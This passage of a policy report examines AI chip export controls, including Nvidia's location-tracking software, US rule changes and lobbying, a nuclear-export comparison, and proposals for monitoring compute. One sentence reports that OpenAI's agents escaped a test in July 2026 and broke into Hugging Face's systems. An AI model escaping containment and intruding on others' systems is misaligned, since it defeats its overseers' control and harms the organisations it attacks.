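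The method would be cheap compared with other enforcement. Transformer cites estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, that it would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, each costing about $25,000 a year. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, at most about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million.

The institute thinks that rolling out the location feature might take as little as six months, and researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible but allows two to four years. The paper also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older firmware is probably not secure enough. An owner who could reinstall old firmware might be able to remove the location feature.

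### Nvidia's measures of November 2026

In December 2025, Nvidia was preparing optional software that could estimate a GPU's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. By November, Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status.

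On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first session with members of Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds, which include Megaspeed, are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software would let them show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

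Visits of this kind have some precedent. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling includes a $120 million order of about 2,400 chips that was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. A single visit shows only that the chips were there that day, so regular electronic checks between visits would help a lot.

The customer installs the Fleet Intelligence program on its own servers, and it sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the program works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chips, but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the last two, so the evidence of identity is weaker for Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200.

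Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits. It has also announced no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The program cannot disable a chip, so Nvidia can pressure customers mainly by refusing further sales.

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1.4 per cent of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025, and a smaller share of the total today. It is also less than a quarter of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China. The share of GPUs covered will rise as foreign neoclouds install the program, but Nvidia has not said how many chips those companies own.

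The requirement leaves out American neoclouds and the hyperscalers, which own most of the world's AI computing power. This may matter little for smuggling, since the main alleged cases involve intermediaries and smaller cloud companies. A more serious gap is that the requirement does not cover foreign firms and universities that run their own servers, or resellers that never switch the chips on. A front company could buy chips without calling itself a neocloud. The program also excludes older A100s and chips from Google, AMD and other designers. It cannot track chips already in China unless their owners choose to install the software.

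## How do sales and demand affect governments' will to control chips?

Nvidia chose which customers must use its tracking software, and it could change that decision. A government that wanted every owner to use such software would have to require it by law, against the wishes of some very rich companies. Governments might have less will to control chips than nuclear fuel because the chip market is so much larger, but American policy from 2022 to 2026 only partly fits that expectation.

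### How a large market could weaken control

Companies that lose sales because of chip controls can lobby against them. The amount they spend is weak evidence of influence, because a company can spend heavily and still fail to change the rules. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a company opposed a measure by name and lawmakers who had supported it then dropped or softened it.

Governments also have a stake in chip sales. Chip companies pay taxes, pension funds hold their shares, and data-centre construction adds to economic growth. If this stake affected policy, officials would relax rules after share prices fell, or mention revenue when they approved a sale.

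Buyer countries may offer investment or diplomatic favours in return for chips. One sign of this would be an exemption from chip controls that followed talks with a country's government and did not match the risk of smuggling there.

Sellers also warn that export controls help foreign competitors, because customers who cannot buy American chips will pay for replacements. AI Frontiers argues that the controls therefore only give a country time before others catch up. Evidence that controls help competitors would be a foreign chip maker that grew faster than it would have without them.

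### The main decisions since 2022

The table lists the main American decisions on chip exports. The Entity List is a government blacklist of foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive American goods.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips sent to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Limits on weaker chips and on sales to more countries | Tighter |
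| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory, and 140 additions to the Entity List | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licences worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| May 2025 | No enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales to China, with 15% of revenue for the government | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule, covering companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
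| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | H200 sales to China, with 25% of revenue for the government | Looser |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Tighter |

Nvidia's data-centre sales grew from about $4 billion a quarter in late 2022 to $89 billion in mid-2026, but the rules did not loosen steadily as sales grew. All four loosening decisions came between May and December 2025, and the government tightened the rules again when the market was at its largest. The change of president in January 2025 fits this pattern better than sales growth does, though President Trump's administration tightened some rules too.

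### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with easy terms for 18 countries and limits on how many chips most others could receive. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That week, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

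Both sellers and buyers had reasons to want the rule gone. BIS said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among the countries whose chip purchases it limited. BIS announced that it was dropping the rule as Trump began a tour of the Gulf, where American companies agreed large chip deals. But the new administration might have dropped its predecessor's rule anyway. It also kept the existing licence requirement for most of the Middle East, so Gulf buyers still needed American approval.

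This was the broadest control on AI chips any American government has adopted. It would have restricted sales to friendly countries as well as to China, but its main requirements never took effect.

### Sales to China for a share of the revenue

The April 2025 restriction on the H20 led Nvidia to take a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The government reversed the restriction in July. In August the White House announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips in China if they gave the government 15 per cent of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). In December Trump agreed to allow sales of the much faster H200 for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

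These payments are the clearest sign that the government had a financial stake in the sales. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of less-advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. A 25 per cent share of that would be $600 million, about five times the yearly budget of BIS's enforcement unit. But that is tiny compared with federal spending of around $7 trillion a year, so the money alone is unlikely to explain the decision.

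Trade talks with China are another explanation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the H20 decision was part of a bargain over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need. The government later suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal (Hill, 2025, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*).

Enforcement slowed at about the same time. BIS added 140 names to the Entity List in one day in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2024), but by mid-November 2026 it had added no company for about a year (The Tribune, *US Senate Banking Committee seeks Lutnick, Jensen's testimony*, 2026). The slowdown could reflect pressure from industry, but it could also reflect an effort to preserve a truce with China.

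### What Nvidia spends in Washington

Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying in 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and almost $5 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. In an official filing, Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million in the first quarter of 2026. It reported $2.15 million for the third. The first-quarter filing mentions the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills, and four of the five lobbyists it lists had worked in Congress or the executive branch.

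Infobae gives higher totals of $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026. But its quarterly figures and the first-quarter filing add up to only about $4.8 million for those nine months. The higher totals may also include amounts reported by outside lobbying firms.

Nvidia's $2.15 million lobbying budget is ordinary for a large technology company. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on lobbying in every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Nvidia's budget equals about two and a half minutes of its sales, which reached $115.8 billion in the quarter to October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Reports 103 Percent Revenue Surge for Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

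Quarterly lobbying totals also leave out other ways of gaining favour. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Nvidia gave $25 million to the White House ballroom project. That is nearly twelve times what it spent on lobbying in the third quarter. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, says the gift came months before the H200 approval, but the timing does not show that the gift caused the approval.

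The best evidence that lobbying worked is the failure of the Gain AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer their most powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China. Its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill in 2025. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reports. But the White House also opposed it, so Nvidia might not have succeeded alone.

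### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The bill would require a way to check where exported chips are. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same idea.

Chip companies resisted the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, joined other trade groups in asking Congress to reconsider its "burdensome" requirements, Transformer reports. Nvidia was worried about losing the trust of foreign customers. China's cybersecurity regulator had questioned whether tracking features could give the United States access to Chinese systems, according to TRT World.

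The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, the month prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

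The claim that the bill was unworkable was also weak because, as Infobae reports, the bill would accept site inspections or sworn statements instead of electronic tracking. Nvidia further weakened the claim in November 2026 when it decided to require tracking from foreign neoclouds. Cost and customer trust were more credible objections, since foreign buyers could turn to a supplier that did not track them.

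### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they could not legally buy. Until then, BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the cloud company sends no goods to the customer. The rule requires a licence if a foreign data centre provides more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the combined score of about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or certain other countries. At $2 an hour per chip, a customer at that limit would pay about $13 million a year.

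Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule makes no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies. The rule does exempt computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, if the exporter reports it. This exemption leaves cloud companies a large group of Chinese customers.

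Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of smuggling. American companies' operations in those countries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Local companies don't get the same exemption, which suggests that buyer countries did not have a strong influence on the rules. At least one buyer government was helping with control, as Malaysia had announced that its data centres would have to disclose their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

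BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, has to promote American business as well as control exports. The rule may also be open to legal challenge, because Congress has not passed a bill BIS asked for that would clearly give it power over remote access.

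### The Senate hearing and the defence bill

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block export licences. The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chip-making equipment to China.

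In late September Nvidia and AMD were still asking the administration to get chip restrictions removed, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Then the Megaspeed investigation became a national scandal, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They had campaigned partly against AI companies and data centres, according to the Hindustan Times, so the industry's size also made it a political target.

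Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently, and that no company alone could stop smuggling. Senator Jim Banks, who had sponsored the Gain AI Act, said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. In a June letter, before the scandal, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had invited Huang to testify about export controls and Nvidia's business in China.

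Just before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to put all three measures in the final defence bill. This was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Trump also wants the bill's funding for the Iran war, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution points out in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

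Sellers did win one change to the Match Act. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing some of their machines in China, but the final version would let them do so with American permission. These companies had more to lose in China than Nvidia did. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, compared with about 2 per cent of Nvidia's in its latest quarter.

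### Profit and security arguments for selling

A security argument for selling chips to China should hold even if Nvidia made no money from the sale. Lutnick made such an argument in 2025 when he said Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD argue controls speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. Some politicians outside the administration also support limited sales. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, would sell China chips weaker than the best American ones, according to NOTUS.

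The argument for dependence works best if China buys chips good enough to keep its developers using American products but too weak to let them catch up. Huang undermined that argument in December 2025, when he told reporters that China would no longer accept weakened chips and that Nvidia should therefore offer the most competitive ones it could. Selling those would do much more to help Chinese developers catch up.

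Chinese policy also limits how dependent on American chips the United States can make China. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips, and by November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling the H200s it had licences for. Investors have put a lot of money into Chinese chip makers since the controls began, which supports the sellers' warning. But Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power Nvidia does, so for now American chips would mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips. That could change if the controls last long enough for Huawei to catch up.

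The government's share of the revenue has no clear security purpose, because a chip is just as useful to a Chinese developer after Nvidia has paid the fee.

### Companies that asked for limits

Companies in the chip market have different interests in export controls. Microsoft publicly supported the Gain AI Act in 2025, when American cloud companies were competing for scarce chips. Export controls can help such buyers by leaving more chips for them and fewer for foreign rivals.

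Nvidia changed its public position in November 2026. It said it was confident that Congress would set appropriate limits on which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities, IANS reports. It also supported a law explicitly authorizing the remote-access rule, according to CBS News. Nvidia gave no figures for the limits it would accept, and it made these statements when new restrictions already looked likely. The statements are better evidence that political pressure can overcome a large company's opposition than that Nvidia wanted controls.

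Some people in the AI industry went further and asked for restraint despite its commercial interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of AI progress and for governments around the world to cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Former employees of AI companies also gave warnings to the New York City Council in October 2026. But slowing development is different from controlling chips, and Anthropic and OpenAI still need large numbers of them.

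### Nuclear sales in the 1970s

The nuclear industry grew out of weapons programmes, and governments paid for most of its early plants. Those governments did not have to persuade the companies in a large private market to accept controls that would reduce their sales. Even so, exporters competed for risky contracts long after Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear weapon could do.

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The deal was worth at least $4 billion, or about $24 billion in today's money. The main supplier, Kraftwerk Union, was a private company owned by Siemens and AEG. France also agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Brazil had turned to West Germany partly because the United States had stopped guaranteeing fuel for new reactors. Chip companies now warn that restrictions similarly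 send customers to rivals.

India had tested a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test showed governments that civilian exports could lead directly to a bomb. In 1975 the main suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on export rules. In 1978 they published guidelines that urged restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. South Korea gave up the French plant in 1976 under American pressure, and France stopped its deliveries to Pakistan in 1978.

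West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, although it announced in 1977 that it would export no more reprocessing plants. Brazil completed only one of the planned reactors.

### How much does market size explain?

Exporters made risky nuclear sales even though the market was small, because a single contract could matter a great deal to one company or government. They were still making such deals thirty years after Hiroshima, despite fear of the bomb. They became more restrained after India's 1974 nuclear test, when both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb and the United States could press its allies.

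AI Frontiers attributes the nuclear system to a unique global consensus about a specific and destructive weapon. There is no comparable consensus about AI yet. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The White House accord that followed in September is voluntary, and the binding chip measures now before Congress mainly aim to keep chips from China. Rivalry with China has moved American lawmakers further than the risks of AI itself have, but it gives China no reason to join them.

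Market size helps explain why chip controls have been slow and incomplete. The Chip Security Act was still not law nineteen months after its introduction. Sellers helped defeat the Gain AI Act, and the Match Act became softer. But market size cannot explain why controls tightened again in late 2026, when Nvidia's sales were higher than ever. The lack of a shared fear seems to matter more for an international agreement, while commercial pressure mainly affects how strict national rules are.

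Political will for a worldwide system may also be weaker than the American record suggests. Nvidia can give up China fairly easily because about 98 per cent of its sales are elsewhere. A rule that reduced its sales everywhere by 10 per cent would cost it nearly $12 billion a quarter, almost five times what it sold to China in the three months to October 2026. Such a rule would also affect American cloud companies and friendly governments, which have had much less reason to object to controls on China.

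## Can control work without counting every chip?

To track every AI chip through every sale, a government would need cooperation from thousands of resellers, small companies and universities. It could get some of the same control by dealing with far fewer parties. Factories could report how many chips they make, or inspectors could monitor only the largest data centres. Cloud companies could record who uses their chips. The most drastic option is to make owners keep their chips in declared buildings under permanent monitoring.

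### Recording output at the factory

Under factory reporting, the companies that make AI processors, make fast memory or package the two together would report how much they produced and who received it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) included a version of this in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They estimate that only two or three TSMC plants support the process used to make most AI chips.

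Inspectors could check the companies' reports against each other. Suppose memory makers reported selling 80 million stacks in a year and each accelerator needed eight. That would be enough memory for 10 million accelerators. If packaging plants reported making only 9 million, inspectors would have to look for the other 8 million stacks, which might be in a warehouse or in a million undeclared accelerators.

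Factory records would quickly cover most computing power because sales grow so fast. Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year and companies sold 100 units of computing power in the year before reporting began. They would have sold 40 units the year before that, 16 the year before that, and so on, for a total of about 167. The first year of reporting would add 250 units, or 60 per cent of all the computing power sold by then. The second would add 625, bringing the recorded share to 84 per cent. After *n* years, the recorded share would be 1 − 1/2.5^n.

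Coverage would rise more slowly if sales growth slowed once reporting began:

| Yearly growth after reporting begins | Share recorded after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 1.5-fold | 47% | 69% | 81% |
| None | 38% | 55% | 64% |

With no growth, the records would take almost nine years to reach 84 per cent, though owners would scrap many older chips before then. A slowdown is plausible, as Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, though it is not statistically significant. Chip buyers may also run short of money. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

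The records would cover a smaller share of the chips than of the computing power. If the number of chips sold grows only 1.6-fold a year, two years of records would cover 84 per cent of the computing power but 61 per cent of the chips.

Factory reporting needs the consent of a few companies and their governments, mainly those of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but not of chip buyers. Taiwan could take part despite its disputed status. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States, an arrangement the MIRI researchers suggest copying. The records would show only how many chips exist and who first received them, so a government would need another method to find out where the chips are now.

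### Overseeing only the large data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, then looks for building permits and company disclosures. Cooling equipment is especially useful evidence because much of it stands outside the building. According to TechSpot, researchers can estimate a site's power use by counting the cooling units and their fans.

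Power use gives only a rough idea of computing power. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known site, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site would have the computing power of about 118,000 H100s. If it were filled with actual H100s, which draw about 1.3 kilowatts each, it would have only 77,000. Purchase records would help establish which chips a site contains.

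In September 2026 Epoch AI had data on 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 13 large American sites with about 15 per cent in November 2025. If the world total in September was about 40 million H100-equivalents, these 86 sites had an average of around 200,000 each. The five largest had nearly 5 million between them, roughly a tenth of the world total.

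The remaining 56 per cent, about 22 million H100-equivalents, would take more work. It would fill 220 sites with 100,000 each or 1,100 sites with 20,000 each. Even 1,100 is fewer than the number of sites the IAEA already covers, but a government would have to find them first. Outsiders also know much less about some countries. Only three of the 86 sites are in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, although the country has about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

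The next table gives the MIRI researchers' view of how hard it is to find clusters of different sizes. It also shows how long each cluster would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations if its H100s ran at half their peak 8-bit speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10^25 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 1 day |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 12 days |
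| 1,000 | Unclear | 4 months |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 3 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 20 years |

Clusters of around 1,000 chips are the most troubling because nobody can be sure of finding them, yet one could pass the EU's threshold in four months. A rule that covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips would miss them.

Governments can study satellite images without anyone's permission, but inspectors need the host country's consent to enter buildings. They would also have to visit some buildings that turned out to contain no hidden data centre. The MIRI researchers suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, since smelters use about as much electricity as large data centres and could hide one.

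### Cloud companies as account-keepers

Governments monitor the flow of money without following every banknote. They require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report large or suspicious transactions, and officials examine the banks' books. Cloud companies could do something similar for computing power, since they already record which customers use which chips and for how long. Ansari describes proposals that would also require them to check who ultimately owns a customer, who runs it and what it plans to use the chips for.

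Al Ramiah and colleagues compare computing controls to income tax, which employers withhold before they pay wages and officials audit afterwards. Similarly, a cloud company would check a large customer before renting out chips, and auditors would later compare the company's records with other evidence. A fleet of 100,000 chips can run for at most 876 million chip-hours a year. If auditors estimated from electricity meters that the chips had been busy 80 per cent of the time, the company should be able to account for about 700 million. If it had recorded only 600 million, auditors would look for the missing 100 million, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running all year.

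This approach would cover a lot of computing power through very few companies. Five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's total, and all five are American, so one government could impose the duty on them. The duty would also reach OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Auditors could compare the companies' purchases with the sellers' records. Epoch AI notes that four or five customers provided about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

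The comparison with banks works less well when a company uses its own chips. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its computing power between Google DeepMind, its other businesses and outside customers. When Google trains a model, there is no outside customer with separate records, so Google would be reporting on itself. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymized usage reports, and that the findings of regulators' inspections should match those reports.

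The United States briefly had a reporting rule of this kind. A 2023 executive order required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report clusters that had very fast networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so the reporting rule applied only to very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the rule evidence that such reporting is practical, though nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if companies or customers tried to cheat.

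This system would not cover companies and universities that run their own servers, or foreign cloud companies unless their governments joined. Customers might also escape it by splitting their work among several providers, as some bank customers split cash deposits to avoid a report. American law makes it a crime to split deposits for this purpose, and a law on computing power could ban splitting work the same way.

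### Gathering chips into declared sites

MIRI's draft treaty would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor continuously. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone could keep two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers outside such a facility, but not three. A single rack of 72 Blackwells would be far over the limit.

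Owners could not avoid the rule just by spreading chips over several buildings. The limit also applies to machines in different places if they are networked to work together or linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, much faster than an ordinary internet connection.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same private owners, if inspectors could monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters, generally those below 1,000 H100-equivalents, would have to move their chips to a monitored site, but would keep them and use them remotely. The MIRI researchers think this would not be too burdensome, since many companies already rent chips in distant data centres. They suggest that governments could buy the chips or offer owners cheap electricity. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use.

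Finding room for the chips could be difficult, because every million H100s moved would need about 1.3 gigawatts of power, roughly what Colossus 2 uses. The treaty's timetable is also inconsistent. Its 120-day deadline applies to all covered clusters, but an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Two years seems more realistic because small clusters are hard to find.

Strict consolidation could be temporary. The MIRI researchers want inspectors on site because they expect owners to be able to defeat remote monitoring of today's chips. They estimate that secure monitoring hardware would take two to five years to develop, plus more time to produce new chips or adapt old ones. After that, inspectors might be able to monitor chips without gathering them together.

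If consolidation worked, it would cover nearly all AI computing power except small groups of chips. About 38 of Nvidia's best gaming cards would fit under the limit. A government could also hide a project from the other members, so the draft would allow inspections of suspected sites and rewards for whistleblowers.

The United States and China would both have to consent to the plan, and each would have a veto over the treaty body's decisions. Both would have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres and force many small owners to give up their machines. The draft would also ban training that uses more than 10^24 calculations, a limit that training for many existing models has exceeded. Governments could adopt consolidation without that ban, which would make the plan somewhat easier to accept.

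### Coverage and cost

| Design | Computing power covered | Intrusion | Political cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory reports | 60% after one year and 84% after two, if growth continues | Low: output and first buyers | Fairly low: a few companies and governments |
| Oversight of large sites | 44% at 86 known sites; more if governments search | None for imagery; moderate for visits | Moderate: host countries must admit inspectors |
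| Cloud accounts | 71% through five American companies | Moderate: customers' identities and usage | Moderate: cloud companies and their customers may object |
| Consolidation | Nearly all, if governments find the smaller clusters | High: constant monitoring and forced moves | Very high: the United States and China must both agree |

The percentages in the table cannot be added together, because the same companies own many of the large sites. The designs would still be more useful together than alone. If factories reported 30 million H100-equivalents in a year and the five hyperscalers' books showed 21 million received, officials would know that 9 million had gone elsewhere. They could then look for those chips among a much smaller group of buyers, using satellite images for the large sites and sales records for the rest.

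### What about the chips already sold?

Factory records cannot cover chips that left the factory before the records began. Supporters of factory reporting can reply that new chips would soon far outnumber old ones, but the MIRI researchers object that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If reporting began with 40 million H100-equivalents already in use, those would be only 16 per cent of a total of 250 million two years later, but still enough for 400 clusters of 100,000.

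The objection is correct, but declarations by cloud companies would greatly reduce the problem. If the five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the older computing power and declared all of it, about 12 million H100-equivalents would remain undeclared. Many of those are in large data centres that governments could find in other ways. The rest would wear out within about six years, but a government that expects dangerous AI in two or three years could not wait that long.

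### What about Huawei?

Huawei's separate suppliers would not report to an American-led system. Huawei will probably produce the equivalent of fewer than 1.3 million H100s in 2026, or less than 4 per cent of world output, but that might still be enough for several very large clusters.

Satellite images can fill part of the gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It estimates that the site has 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. That would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If outside researchers can study a site of this size, the American government can presumably find similar ones. Smaller Chinese sites would be much harder to find without Chinese sales records.

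Reliable records of Huawei's output would need China's consent. Threatening to withhold chips might persuade other countries, but it is a weak threat against China, which makes its own and wants its companies to use them. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, which is a better incentive. China might accept inspectors in its factories in return for the advanced chips that American rules now deny it, but it would have to trust the United States to keep selling them.

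### What if AI needs less hardware?

All four designs assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of computing power, but better software reduces the amount needed each year. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs a cluster of 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 of the same chips two years from now, and about 40 in five years. Oversight of large sites would start to miss dangerous clusters within a few years unless officials kept lowering the size limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of seven.

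Whether control can work without counting every chip depends on what governments want to achieve. If they mainly want to know about the most capable models, overseeing large sites could work for much longer, because leading developers use both better software and more chips. Belfield relies on this assumption and accepts that his proposals would be much less useful if it failed. If governments want to stop anyone from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the limit on computing power has to keep falling. Sastry and colleagues point out that some specialized models may be dangerous despite needing little computing power.

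Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits, using tests of what models trained with less computation can do. That would help officials keep the limits up to date, but it would not make small clusters easier to find. MIRI's draft treaty would ban some research into better training methods and more efficient chips in order to slow these advances. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, but policing their work would be at least as intrusive as monitoring chips.

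Running models, as opposed to training them, is also getting more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. The estimate of agent capacity accounts for memory and connection speeds, which H100-equivalents leave out. Factories would need to report these too, or officials could badly underestimate what a year's output of chips could do.
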